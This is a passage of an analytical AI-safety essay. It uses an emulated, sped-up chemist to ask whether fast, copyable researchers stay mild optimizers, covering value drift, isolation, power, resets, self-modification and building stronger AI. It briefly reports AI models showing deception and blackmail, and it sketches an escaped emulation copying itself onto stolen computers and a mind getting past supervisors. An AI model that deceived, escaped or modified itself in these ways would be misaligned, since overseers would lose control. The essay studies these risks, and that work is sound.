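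Teams were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program, notice that it harmed patients and try to fix it. These three behaviors statistically explained 84 percent of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task, but explained the news results less clearly. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification combined with a safety lead who had authority to change any part of the program.

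### From AI teams to copied people

People also leave problems to others. Srinivasan and colleagues cite research on bystanders in emergencies and on the *Challenger* disaster. Copies might be especially prone to this because they tend to make the same choice. If nine different people each independently have a 10 percent chance of checking the whole project, there is a 61 percent chance that at least one will check it. The chance stays at 10 percent for nine copies in the same state if they all decide alike.

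Other features of the AI teams may not apply to copies of the chemist. Developers train these models to follow instructions, so an agent with a narrow job has a strong reason to stay within it, even when it sees a problem elsewhere. The chemist remembers a career in which she was sometimes responsible for dealing with other people's mistakes. She also has a reputation and a life outside the laboratory, which AI instances lack. In that respect, the AI teams are closer to Shulman's superorganism than to a clan of people on contracts.

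The experiments also tested only part of mildness. They measured how groups traded safety or ethics against other goals, and Shen and colleagues found that AI organizations produced the most extreme trade-offs. But none tested whether a group would keep searching after finding a good-enough result or would build a stronger optimizer.

Appointing a safety lead is the easiest lesson to apply to a human laboratory. In the AI teams, the lead was another instance of the same model and still helped, so a copy of the chemist might do the job reasonably well. An outsider would be a better choice, because a copy is unlikely to notice dangers that the chemist always misses.

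## Centuries of work without death

An organization of copies keeps the chemist's good character only as long as each copy does. Her colleagues can vouch for her character over a career of perhaps forty years. At 1,000 times human speed, she would live through 500 years in about six months, and nobody has observed how a person's character changes over that long. Four things could change her in that time: ordinary value drift (gradual changes in what she wants that her earlier self might reject), isolation from a slow outside world, growing power over other people, and errors in the emulation.

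### Ordinary drift

People's aims change over decades without anything going wrong. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an online essay from 2025, treats this as a fairly minor problem. It argues that emulating a person may be the only reliable way to get a powerful agent that shares that person's aims. It claims that a typical emulation would care at least a little about the person it was copied from and would protect her from harm, and it makes the stronger claim that some people's emulations could serve the original's wishes almost perfectly.

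The essay treats the weaker claim as safe if the operators behave sensibly. Forced labor or torture could turn an emulation against its original, and running it 10,000 times faster than everything around it might drive it insane, but a competent scheme would do neither. According to the essay, the long run is less certain. Without deliberate countermeasures, the emulation would drift away from the original's state of mind and would have to keep studying her to know what she wanted. Near-perfect agreement would probably decay into the weaker kind of caring, or perhaps into something worse.

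An emulation could stay devoted to the original chemist without being a mild optimizer, for example by testing a million catalysts on her behalf.

In the discussion below the essay, one commenter doubted that a fast copy would stay close to its original for long, because the commenter's own values had changed in ten years. The essay's defender replied that people usually endorse such changes. The commenter thought this was mostly a tautology, because people judge their old values by their new ones, and suggested that it would be fairer to ask the earlier self, who might be horrified by the changes after several hundred years. The defender answered that adult minds are much more stable than children's.

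Human lives are too short to settle whether a person's values drift entirely or partly persist. Suppose her values at the start and end of a decade have a correlation of 0.9. If they drift entirely, the correlation after n decades is 0.9^n. If half of the variation comes from a permanent temperament and only the rest fades, the correlation could be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^n, which also gives 0.9 after one decade.

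| Subjective years | Correlation if everything drifts | Correlation if half is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 500 | 0.005 | 0.50 |

At the end of a career, the two possibilities differ by only about 0.05, which even a careful survey could miss. After 500 years, the chemist is either no more like her original than a stranger is, or about as much like her original as she was after 100 years.

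Some proposals depend on a person changing for the better over a very long time. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to specify an AI's goal precisely by defining it as whatever an emulated person would eventually decide on, given a simulated environment with enormous computing power and as much time as she needed. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, and he did not think it was an adequate solution to controlling AI.

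Critics replied that that environment might twist the person in ways nobody can predict. They suggested settling questions about values early and leaving technical problems to the later selves. The chemist could do this by writing down what counts as a good enough catalyst before her centuries of work begin.

In Christiano's tree of copies, each copy works only briefly, so nobody has to live for centuries. But the content of the questions and answers that the copies pass to one another could drift.

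### A slow and distant world

Isolation can spoil a researcher's work even if her values stay the same. In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, the essayist Gwern examined a room from the anime series *Dragon Ball Z* in which a year passes during one day outside. The door stays shut and no messages get in or out until the year ends. Gwern concluded that scientists would have surprisingly little use for it. Researchers find mistakes by explaining and defending their work, and people are worse at criticizing their own ideas than other people's. Someone alone for a year could easily pursue an approach that leads nowhere or reinvent a standard method from another field. A group would do somewhat better but could fall into groupthink. Gwern thought academics who shut themselves away for a thousand years would almost certainly waste their talents.

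A researcher also fails to be a mild optimizer when she pursues an unproductive line of research and nobody stops her, because she takes it much further than her colleagues would have allowed.

Emulations can escape most of these problems. As Gwern pointed out, they can stay connected to the internet, switch to another task while they wait for a reply, or slow down to normal speed. At 365 times human speed, a web page that takes one second to load seems to take six minutes, which is annoying but much better than waiting up to a year for the door to open. So the chemist's isolation is partly her choice or her operators' choice. Copies of herself could keep her company, though they would share her blind spots.

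Hanson's former student Dourado was more pessimistic in *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy*. Dourado observed that humans are already badly adapted to modern life, with its grains, candy and days spent sitting at desks, and expected emulated minds to be worse off. But most people at desks do not go mad, and operators could give an emulation a simulated body and pleasant surroundings. Dourado's argument is a reason to expect some kind of trouble, but it doesn't show how bad it would be.

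Evidence from people in isolation covers only much shorter periods. In the Mars500 experiment, which ended in 2011, six men spent 520 days in a mock spacecraft in Moscow, with delayed communication for much of the time. One reported symptoms of depression in 93 percent of the weeks, while two showed no disturbance or distress. The crew reported conflicts with mission control about five times as often as conflicts with one another.

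That last result is a bad sign for a fast chemist with slow overseers, since people can easily come to see those on the other side of a delay as an obstacle. However, six healthy volunteers who knew the end date are a small and unusual sample. At 1,000 times human speed, 520 days would pass in about twelve and a half hours. Prisoners in solitary confinement fare much worse, with high rates of self-harm, but many were already ill, and they were confined as punishment.

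### Power over other people

A chemist with centuries of experience, a million copies and control of a laboratory would have more power than any human researcher has had. Wei Dai's worry that human values may fail in unfamiliar conditions applies here even if she never becomes corrupt. She learned what is fair to her colleagues when they could argue back in real time. She has no practice dealing with people when an hour's conversation takes 42 days for her, or with copies she can pause and delete.

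Several commenters on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* worried about ordinary abuse instead. One argued that big differences in power have led to abuse throughout history, and that uploading would allow bigger differences than ever before. In this view, people could run private servers full of emulations and do whatever they liked to them without anyone noticing. The essay's defender replied that society should emulate many people, certainly more than ten, so that the decent ones could band together and enforce norms against the others. That safeguard wouldn't help in a laboratory staffed by copies of one person, who would all have the same weaknesses.

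Experiments on power are a weaker guide than their fame suggests. In 1971, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo assigned student volunteers to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford. He ended the experiment after six of the planned fourteen days because of the guards' cruelty. Archival recordings later showed that the staff had coached guards to be tough. When the psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran another mock prison with the BBC, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and lost control.

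Some laboratory findings about feeling powerful have also failed to replicate. In 2010, Dana Carney and two colleagues reported that holding an expansive posture for a few minutes changed people's hormones and made them take more risks, based on a sample of 42. When Eva Ranehill's team repeated the experiment in 2015 with 200 people, the participants felt more powerful, but their hormones and behavior did not change.

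In a better test, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) gave participants real control over money by putting them in charge of groups and letting them raise their own pay at the group's expense. Leaders did this more often when they had more followers and more options. Honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. This is a fairly direct warning against relying on the chemist's good record, though a game for modest sums is very different from running a laboratory for a century.

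Corruption of this kind doesn't necessarily make her optimize harder. A leader who takes too much pay may only want a comfortable life. Power threatens mildness mainly because it removes the people who could refuse her requests.

### Errors in the emulation

A faulty emulation could change the chemist even if a biological chemist in her position would have stayed the same. *Human Minds are Fragile*, a short online post, argues that very small physical changes can greatly alter how a person behaves. A small dose of LSD changes what people believe for several hours, and damage to one region behind the forehead makes patients more willing to approve of harming one person to save several. But some of the post's examples are exaggerated. Magnetic stimulation of the amygdala does not turn people into would-be serial killers, and stimulation from outside the skull does not reach the amygdala directly.

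Thinking from moment to moment is fairly robust. Some people can still reason and talk after losing large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery. Learning depends on finer chemistry. Antidepressants alter how people process emotions, benzodiazepines make it harder to form new memories, and lack of sleep weakens existing ones. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would therefore probably seem normal at first and change gradually.

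Such an error would be hard to catch in testing. Suppose a faulty rule makes the chemist more persistent each day by one ten-thousandth of the standard deviation among people. After a subjective year, she has moved by 0.04 standard deviations, which no personality test would detect. After 500 years, if nothing pulls her back, she has moved by 18 standard deviations and is far more persistent than any human who has ever lived. Many processes in a biological brain pull such traits back toward normal, but engineers would have to reproduce those processes correctly too.

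### What death does to a field

Death limits how far all these changes can build up. It also removes people from positions of influence, and there is good evidence from science on the effects of this. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened to life-science fields after a leading figure died. The title alludes to the physicist Max Planck's remark that new truths win because their opponents eventually die.

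Azoulay and colleagues started with 12,935 elite scientists, about 5 percent of the profession in the United States, and identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. The median age at death was 61. For each star's recent papers, an algorithm found other articles on the same topic by comparing words and keywords, not citations or co-authorship. This gave 3,076 small subfields that had lost a star. They compared these with 31,142 subfields of similar stars who were still alive, and left the stars' own papers out of the count.

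After a death, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison fields, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Co-authors had written about 11 percent of the papers, so these changes imply a rise of about 5 percent in total papers. The direct estimate of that rise was 5.2 percent, but it was too imprecise to rule out no change. Both the fall among co-authors and the rise among everyone else grew over the following years.

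The new work was disproportionately important. Among papers by people who had never worked with the star, the number in the top 1 percent by citations rose by about 38 percent, while the number in the bottom quarter did not clearly change. Most of the growth came from newcomers to the subfield rather than from the star's rivals. They worked on its central topics but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, and they mostly added to existing knowledge without overturning it.

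The stars apparently did little to block outsiders. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that recommend grants for the National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge someone so eminent. In subfields whose star had more citations than the median, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13 percent after the star died, compared with roughly 4 percent in the others. There was weaker evidence that surviving co-authors could keep outsiders out of a field when they held influential positions or won much of its funding.

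An entrenched aim can survive without anyone defending it aggressively. If the chemist remains the leading expert on one type of catalyst for 500 years, other chemists may avoid the subject however politely she treats them. Her copies make this worse because they are co-authors who never leave. When a star scientist dies, her own work ends and the people around her put in less effort, but deleting one copy of the chemist has neither effect.

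The study does not show that longer lives would be bad for science overall. Azoulay and colleagues found that the newcomers did not publish more in total, so their contributions came at the expense of work in other fields. The stars had probably done far more good than harm over their careers. In an earlier version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the stars tended to hold their positions "a bit too long". The results may not carry over to fields such as pure mathematics or particle physics, where research teams are structured differently.

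Entrenchment also doesn't simply increase with age. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, and it was small for older ones. Earlier research also found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower than newcomers to accept revolutionary theories. Death may therefore help by vacating a position rather than by removing a stubborn person. If so, a laboratory could get much of the same benefit by moving the chemist and all her copies to a new subject every few decades.

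### Resetting to a saved state

Operators could also prevent long subjective lives by regularly replacing each copy with a fresh one, as in Shulman's superorganism, but the fresh copy would have learned nothing from the work.

A catalyst project might take the chemist a year, or 2,000 hours in eight-hour days. The operators load the same saved copy every morning, and she spends the last half hour of each day writing notes for later copies. If one day's notes take two minutes to read and every copy reads all of them, reading takes 100 minutes on day 51. On day 226 it takes seven and a half hours, which leaves no time for research. By then the copies have done about 850 hours of research, so the project stalls before it is half finished.

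She can avoid this by keeping the notes short. If every copy reads a one-hour summary, she has six and a half hours left for research, and the project takes 308 days instead of 250. The delay is tolerable, but by the last morning the summary has to cover 307 days of work, which leaves about 12 seconds for each day. Later copies know only what earlier copies chose to record about the project. They also lose the skill that comes with practice, so the project would take longer than 308 days.

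Aims can change through the notes even though every copy starts with the same values. Suppose the original chemist would test ten candidates for each part of the catalyst before settling on one. The notes include this number, and each copy raises it by 1 percent because the work went well that day. The operators delete each copy that evening. Each change is small, but after 307 handovers the number has grown to about 210.

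A fresh copy might notice that the standard has risen, because she remembers thinking that ten was plenty. But she reads that 307 earlier copies, who knew the project better, all moved it in the same direction, and she has an hour to decide whether to trust them. A better safeguard is to keep the original aims in a file that no copy can edit and to use the notes only for findings. This would stop copies from openly raising the standard. The findings can still mislead, for example if the notes describe every promising extreme candidate and omit the ordinary ones that worked.

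The operators could instead save a new state once a month, after the chemist has learned something worth keeping. This preserves her skills along with any change in her values. Before adopting a new state, they could have a copy from the first day question it and review its plans. They should always use the first-day copy, because a copy from the previous month might approve a small change every time. But a copy with one day's knowledge may have trouble judging one that has worked on the problem for years.

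A daily reset works better against some of the four causes than against others:

| Cause of change | What a daily reset removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drift | Changes in each copy's own values | Changed aims in the notes |
| Isolation | Months or years of loneliness | A project that outsiders rarely correct |
| Power | Habits formed over years in charge | The power itself, used by someone new to it |
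| Emulation errors | Faults that build up through learning | Faults in the saved state, which every copy shares |

Resetting therefore helps much more with the chemist's mind than with the project. She would also have to accept being deleted every evening, which many decent people would refuse.

### Which way drift leads

The chemist could change without becoming more dangerous. Over 500 years she might lose interest in catalysts, take up music, or decide that most research isn't worth doing. In the year-long project, the standard reached 210 candidates only because every copy raised it by 1 percent. If each copy had been equally likely to raise or lower it by 1 percent, the final number would typically have been between about 8 and 12.

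Some causes of change have a likely direction. Easy success tends to raise people's standards, as Simon proposed. Isolation lets a researcher go further down whatever path she is on, and people stop refusing her once she has power. Emulation errors could increase or decrease her motivation, as drugs that act on dopamine can. Certain Parkinson's drugs that imitate dopamine make some patients gamble compulsively, while drugs that block it can leave people without motivation.

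Selection can push random drift in one direction. Suppose a thousand separate lines of copies work on such projects, and their standards drift up or down at random. At the end of each year, the laboratory continues only the tenth of the lines with the highest standards, because those lines produce the best catalysts. The typical standard rises by about 36 percent a year and passes 210 candidates after ten years, although no copy was inclined to raise it. Shulman described an extreme form of this, in which competing colonizers of space evolve to spend nearly all the resources they can reach on colonizing faster, leaving little for lives worth living.

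A single chemist with no competitors faces a milder version of the problem, because some changes are harder to reverse than others. Someone obsessed with a goal has a reason to protect it from later change, while someone with many passing interests does not. Suppose she has a 1 percent chance in each decade of developing an obsession that never fades. The risk is about 4 percent over a forty-year career and about 39 percent over 500 years. If she also had a 10 percent chance of recovering in each decade, the long-run probability that she is obsessed would be only about 9 percent. Boredom, friends and new interests are therefore worth preserving in an emulation, even though they reduce its output.

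Her tastes might also limit the damage. The defender of *Alignment as uploading with more steps* expected most personal preferences to have diminishing returns, so a person with vast resources would care less about getting more. This is plausible for comfort and company, but less so for a scientist's desire to know whether a better catalyst exists.

A thoughtful chemist would foresee some of this. If she wants her present aims to guide the work in 500 years but does not trust her later self to keep them, she has a reason to build a machine that will keep pursuing them.

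## When the researcher builds a stronger optimizer

Guarding her aims for 500 years would be an unusual reason to build such a machine. Most people build machines to save work, and the third test of mildness has to catch that case. Arbital gives the example of a person who gets lazy and builds an AI. A judge who looked only at the person's effort would call her mild, however hard the AI optimized.

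### A small effort with extreme results

In the exponential case, the chemist's usual search for a catalyst above 2.3 takes ten tries and 1 unit of effort on average. Suppose she could instead halve her effort to 0.5 by writing a program that scores a million candidates by calculation. If the program returns the top scorer, the expected result rises from 3.3 to 14.4, and the selection she applies rises from about three bits to 20.

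She could just as easily have told the program to return the first candidate that scores above 2.3. That version picks at random from the top tenth of the candidates, which makes it a quantilizer with q = 0.1. Its expected harm is at most ten times that of a random pick, while the limit for the version that returns the top scorer is a million times. Arbital points out that taking the highest-ranked option is often just as easy as taking a random good one, so someone who only wants to save time has no particular reason to write the milder version.

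The test can't rule out every optimizer, since even a thermostat pushes one part of the world toward a set temperature, and chemists fit curves by computer every day. Arbital's remedy is to treat the optimizing power of whatever an agent builds as part of the agent's own. This is easy for the screening program because we can count its candidates, but nobody knows how to count the options a general AI thinks up for itself.

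Removing the chemist's limits can make delegation less tempting as well as more. If she never tires, she has less need for a labor-saving machine. Speeding her up also makes computers seem slow to her. At 1,000 times human speed, she would wait 250 subjective years for an AI that takes three months to train.

Her employer has a stronger motive, because the most profitable job for her may be designing her own replacement. By rough estimates, a literal emulation of her occupies 20,000 chips and costs $40,000 an hour. The same chips could run more than a thousand copies of a large AI model that needs 8 to 16 chips per copy.

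### Von Neumann with his own source code

She could also make herself the stronger optimizer. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, discussed with the investor Jaan Tallinn how capable a mind must be before it can make itself superintelligent. Yudkowsky put the threshold not far above the human level and possibly below it. He thought the mathematician John von Neumann could very likely do it if he could run some chains of thought at high serial speed, access his own source code and try out branches of himself. Fear of damaging his own values might make von Neumann more cautious, however. Yudkowsky thought noticeably less clever people might manage it too, but he was less sure of that.

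The remark is an expert's hunch, offered without argument, and only part of it concerns the sped-up scientist. The thought experiment includes high serial speed, and also branches if they are plain copies. Access to source code goes beyond the thought experiment, and would be of little use if, as Hanson assumes, nobody understands the brains they copy.

In practice, self-modification would be hard to exclude. An emulation is a set of files, and operators who can copy the files can also change them. A laboratory could prevent self-modification only by controlling who can write to those files.

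Changing a mind also doesn't require understanding it. In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, which presented joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon compared the brain to badly tangled code that nobody designed for improvement. But she said that evolution improved brains by trying variations, and that people could do the same.

Suppose one random change in a thousand makes the chemist a better researcher, and the improvement takes a subjective month of work to show. A thousand versions running at 1,000 times human speed would produce about one improvement every 43 minutes. Many of the other 999 would be damaged versions of her. Anyone who keeps running this process has to be comfortable with that, and is unlikely to be among the most careful researchers.

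A month of work shows much less about a scientist's values than about her skill. If each accepted change had a 5 percent chance of altering what she wants in a way the tests miss, her values would have only about an 8 percent chance of surviving fifty changes. Von Neumann's caution is therefore well founded, and a scientist who cares about her aims has good reason to leave her own mind alone. But I would not expect the caution to last through many edits, because a change that made her bolder might well raise her output, and the bolder version would then decide about the next change.

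A researcher who is cautious about editing copies of herself ought to be just as cautious about building a separate AI, whose values may start out further from hers than those of any edited copy. But she may worry less about the AI, because building it doesn't change her own mind.

### Would a world of emulations last?

Salamon argued that emulation is "not a stable state". If human researchers can design a general AI, emulated ones can design it faster, so a world of emulations ends either with such an AI or with a lasting halt to research. She thought the present world was unstable too, and that both eventually lead to totalitarianism, extinction, or a controlled or uncontrolled intelligence explosion (a runaway process of AI improving AI).

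The long-lived emulation economy in Hanson's *The Age of Em* depends on AI being very hard to build. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016) says the book assumes AI is too difficult to arrive in time to shape that economy. But a problem's difficulty depends partly on how much thinking it takes, and emulations would supply an enormous amount of thinking.

Suppose that designing human-level AI from scratch would take 10,000 people 200 years, or two million researcher-years. A million emulations running at fifty times human speed could do that much thinking in about 15 days if they could divide the work perfectly. If some ideas had to be developed in sequence, and the longest sequence took 20 subjective years, they would need about five months. But if a tenth of the original 200 years was spent waiting for computers to finish experiments, and nobody could speed those up, they would still need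 at least 20 calendar years. The emulation-only world might therefore last for weeks or for decades, depending on how much of AI research is thinking rather than waiting for experiments.

Bostrom called the later step from emulations to AI a second transition. According to *Superintelligence 27*, another guide from the reading group on his book, he expected it to be less explosive than a direct jump to AI, because the new AI would enter a world already full of fast minds. Controlling the AI should also be easier if its overseers are closer to it in ability. But people would have to survive two transitions, and he was unsure whether the total risk would be lower.

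As a hypothetical example, if a direct jump to AI carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and the arrival of emulations carries 3 percent, building emulations first is safer only if the later transition to AI carries less than about 7.2 percent. Emulations would have to reduce the risk from AI by more than a quarter to offset the risk of their own arrival.

We may not be able to choose whether emulations or the stronger optimizer comes first. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, concludes that if emulations ever come, they will probably come in the distant future, after human-level AI, or both. If so, by the time the chemist was emulated, somebody would already have built the stronger optimizer, perhaps with help from AI systems, which do part of AI research today.

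### Brain models that help AI first

Work toward emulation could also produce a strong optimizer before it produces an emulated chemist. To emulate a person, engineers must learn how neurons respond, how synapses change with experience and how regions of the brain work together. They will learn these things piece by piece, and an AI company can use a good learning rule without emulating the rest of the brain. Researchers will also have scanned insect brains, mouse brains and parts of monkey brains years before anyone runs a human emulation, and those data will be useful as soon as they exist.

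When engineers can't measure a mechanism, they can train a machine-learning program to stand in for it, but filling gaps this way makes the problem worse. The patched model may work better without being more human. It could match the chemist for half a minute but gradually diverge from her over a day. Critics of emulation research therefore worry most about a project that stalls most of the way through, because it would give AI companies useful parts without producing a trustworthy person.

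Supporters of emulation accept much of this. Salamon listed hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience as the inputs to emulation and said all three also speed up brain-like AI. She did not know whether emulation or brain-like AI would gain more. *Superintelligence 27* reports that attempts at emulation may yield "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows from the brain without copying any particular person, and that this is probably bad.

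The argument is weaker than it was when AI seemed to need a breakthrough from neuroscience. AI has become very capable without detailed brain models, and even critics of emulation research don't claim that brain science has contributed much to AI so far. Partial brain models might now add little. Any remaining danger comes from the people trying to make the chemist, and her good character can't reduce it because she doesn't exist yet.

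### What emulated researchers could do instead

Fast researchers can use their extra time to make AI safer. Salamon imagined a project with a four-year lead over its nearest rival, roughly the American lead with the atomic bomb. If its emulations ran 1,000 times faster than people, the lead would give them 4,000 years to design careful safety measures. At the fivefold speed that looks feasible for a literal emulation, they would get 20 years. Either way, they would have only four years of outside time for training and testing AI systems, so most of the extra work would have to be theory.

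Slow computers also have a safety advantage. Salamon repeated Yudkowsky's joke about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the IQ needed to destroy the world drops one point every 18 months as computers improve. Emulations speed up along with the computers, so to them the machines would seem to stop getting faster, and they could more easily keep track of the AI programs they were testing.

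In *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* (2011), Hanson reasoned that if nobody can prove in advance that an AI is safe, people would have to control it as it runs, which works better when the controllers are numerous and fast compared with the AI. He gave this argument little weight because he doubted that a single machine would suddenly take over the world. The argument also depends on how fast the controllers are relative to the AI. If emulated overseers run at five times human speed and the AI at fifty, the AI gets ten hours of thought for each of theirs.

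The researchers could decide not to build the AI. This is Salamon's lasting halt, and speed makes it harder to keep. For emulations running at 1,000 times human speed, a ten-year ban would last 10,000 subjective years, about twice as long as written history. Each generation of copies could reopen the question, and everyone outside the agreement would also have to refrain from building the AI.

Emulations might still keep such a ban better than people would. Salamon argued that copies would share values and that minds that do not expect to die would take a longer view. Governments could also prepare rules for emulations more easily than for an AI of unknown design, because emulations resemble people.

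Self-interest might help too. Emulations who feared captivity on private servers might demand inspections of every large computer, and these inspections would uncover secret AI projects. Emulations would also do much of the work that companies now want AI for, so companies would have less reason to build it, at least until AI is much cheaper.

The choice of person affects how easily the researcher could build a stronger optimizer. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) recommends choosing someone who knows AI research and understands its dangers, and argues for uploading a whole team of AI safety researchers in case one of them goes wrong. But such a team would be unusually well equipped to build a powerful AI. A chemist would have to learn how first, though at 1,000 times human speed a five-year training would take less than two days.

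### Stolen computers and open code

All these replies assume that the researchers and their employers control the machines. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded that the danger seems to depend closely on the balance between attack and defense in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processors' time, but it is more likely to destabilize relations between countries if that time is easy to steal.

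An escaped emulation could steal the hardware it needs to copy itself. Suppose each copy can run on one ordinary computer and takes over one more computer a day to run another copy. After 20 days there would be about a million copies. A copy that needs 20,000 specialized chips can't spread this way without someone noticing, so emulations are safer while they need that much hardware.

A thief could also steal the chemist's files. She may have promised never to build a strong AI, but the thief can start her from any saved state, tell her any story and delete her if she refuses. If one story in a thousand would persuade her, the thief needs about a thousand attempts. Her good character offers much less protection once someone else can choose among her responses.

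Eckersley and Sandberg's view of openness also depends on whether the computers that run emulations can be made secure. If they can, Eckersley and Sandberg thought that publishing the technology would make it safer, but if insecurity is deep and unavoidable, openness might be more dangerous. They saw some reason to expect good security and tentatively favored open science and open-source software. The risk of self-modification is a reason for more restriction, because avoiding it would require everyone who has the software to refrain from experimenting on the minds it runs.

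They also thought the order of discoveries mattered. Emulation seemed safer if it came early, when slower processors would make its effects more gradual. With less confidence, they thought it might be safer to scan brains before fully understanding them, because more emulations would then exist at the start.

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated 100,000 possible futures to see which technology would arrive last. He then repeated the simulation with different historical data on computing power.

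| Last technology to arrive | Share of futures, main data | Share of futures, other data | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 56% | 32% | Plenty of warning, with few emulations at first |
| Brain scanning | 8% | 17% | Many emulations copied from a few people |
| Neuroscience | 35% | 51% | Sudden arrival, possibly of many or very fast emulations |

If computing power is the last requirement for human emulation to be met, engineers can emulate small animals for years before they can afford to emulate a human, and a million dollars buys at most one human emulation at first. But if neuroscience is last, the hardware already exists, and in some of the simulated futures a million dollars buys billions of emulations. Sandberg warned that the inputs were largely his own guesses, and the shares changed between the two sets of data, so their exact values mean little.

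Hanson likewise expected the least disruption if computing power came last and the most if models of brain cells came last, so he favored hurrying work on cell models. But that research is also the most likely to let AI companies emulate a useful part of a brain before anyone can emulate a whole one. Hurrying it to make the arrival of emulations less disruptive may therefore also bring forward the AI that emulations are supposed to help control.

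### The researcher's conduct and the machine's

The risk from a careful chemist's own work is probably smaller than the risk from an AI she might build. Let a be the chance that her own research causes a catastrophe, b the chance that she builds a stronger optimizer, and h the chance that this optimizer, if built, causes one. When all three are small, the total risk is roughly a + b × h. If a is 0.1 percent, b is 10 percent and h is 20 percent, the total is about 2.1 percent, and about 95 percent of that comes from the optimizer.

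These numbers are invented, and careless management could reverse the result. In the earlier example, choosing the top scorer among 100,000 proposals gave a 9.5 percent chance of a disastrous plan, even though no one built an AI. But the worst outcome is larger if the chemist does build one. Speeding her up or copying her leaves her with human ideas, and a toxic catalyst usually does its damage slowly enough for people to withdraw it. An AI that can improve itself would not be limited to human ideas and could do damage too quickly for people to withdraw it. It would also keep running if she changed her mind or her employer deleted her.

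Most of the risk therefore comes from what she builds, and the best chance to prevent it is before she builds it. Reducing h requires solving a hard technical problem, while b depends on her judgment and on the orders and access her employer gives her. Her laboratory can't easily tell when she has searched too long for a catalyst. It can more easily notice when she asks for permission to edit her own files, enough computing power to train a large AI, or a connection for releasing software to the outside world.

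## How far AI research systems fit the thought experiment

AI agents already have some of the access that the chemist would have to ask for. They write and run code, search the internet and start experiments, and their developers can run as many copies as the hardware allows. Since no emulated scientist exists, these agents are the only fast, copyable researchers anyone can observe. How much we can learn about the chemist from them depends on how closely they resemble her.

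### What the country of geniuses contains

Amodei's "country of geniuses" is faster and also more capable than the chemist, who keeps the talents she started with. Amodei defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems and write difficult programs from scratch. It can do anything a person could do remotely through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments. Given a task that takes days or weeks, it works alone and asks for clarification when necessary, as a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment.

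The definition dates from 2024. The January 2026 essay repeats it and adds a population of 50 million, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. The figures for speed don't quite agree. The definition gives roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, while a later passage has AI running hundreds of times faster than people but concludes that the country takes ten cognitive actions for each of ours. The discrepancy matters less than it seems to. If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting, thinking 10 times faster speeds up the whole project 5.3 times, and thinking 100 times faster speeds it up only 9.2 times.

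Amodei thinks AI models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the human writing they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among these instead of creating a new goal. He rejects the view that models do what their trainers ask and so have no source of dangerous impulses, because models have already shown obsessions, laziness, deception and blackmail. He also rejects the argument that, because power helps with nearly all hard tasks, training on many of them inevitably teaches a system to seek it. He thinks this argument wrongly assumes that a system has a single narrow goal and pursues it cleanly.

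If he is right, AI motives are less alien than they might have been, but they still originate differently from the chemist's. She is one decent person with a known history, while a model starts with material from every kind of character, including the rebellious machines of science fiction, and developers try to bring out a good one.

| Feature | Copied chemist | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Perhaps five times human speed at first | 10 to 100 times in Amodei's forecast |
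| Hardware per copy | About 20,000 chips | About 8 to 16 chips for a large model |
| Fatigue | Removed by assumption | None, though long tasks can make its work less consistent |
| Source of motives | Childhood, career and relationships | Human writing, then training on tasks and rules |
| Body | Simulated or absent | None |
| Social life | She remembers one and may keep it | Instructions and messages |

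The chemist's restraint comes partly from an upbringing and social life that an AI agent lacks, so the agent's restraint has to come from training or from limits that its operators set. Anthropic relies partly on a written "constitution" of values. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* that Amodei wanted the company to train its Claude models by the end of 2026 so that they almost never go against the spirit of the constitution.

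An AI's motives may not have to be human-like to be safe. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* criticizes a central argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith's own approach to safety depends on controlling AIs' motives and options well enough to use their labor.

### Does skill at science bring a drive for control?

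Training can make an AI system restrained only if training it to solve hard problems does not undo that restraint. Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated a version of this question online on September 5, 2021. Yudkowsky started from the view that alignment is "really actually quite extremely difficult". Ngo thought AI might do a great deal of valuable science before it became dangerous.

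Ngo's argument rests on where human ambition comes from. People evolved to want influence over others because their ancestors competed for food, mates and status. Science came much later, as a by-product. An AI trained on theorems and experiments could instead be very good at science and have little interest in beating rivals.

Yudkowsky distinguished shallow problem-solving, which reuses familiar patterns, from a deeper kind that finds new routes to a result. He thought the deeper kind was general. Evolution selected people for making stone tools and outwitting one another, and the same abilities later took them to the Moon. On this view, a system that can solve an unfamiliar scientific problem has learned to search for actions that bring about an outcome. It can use the same search to get past a locked door or an unwilling supervisor.

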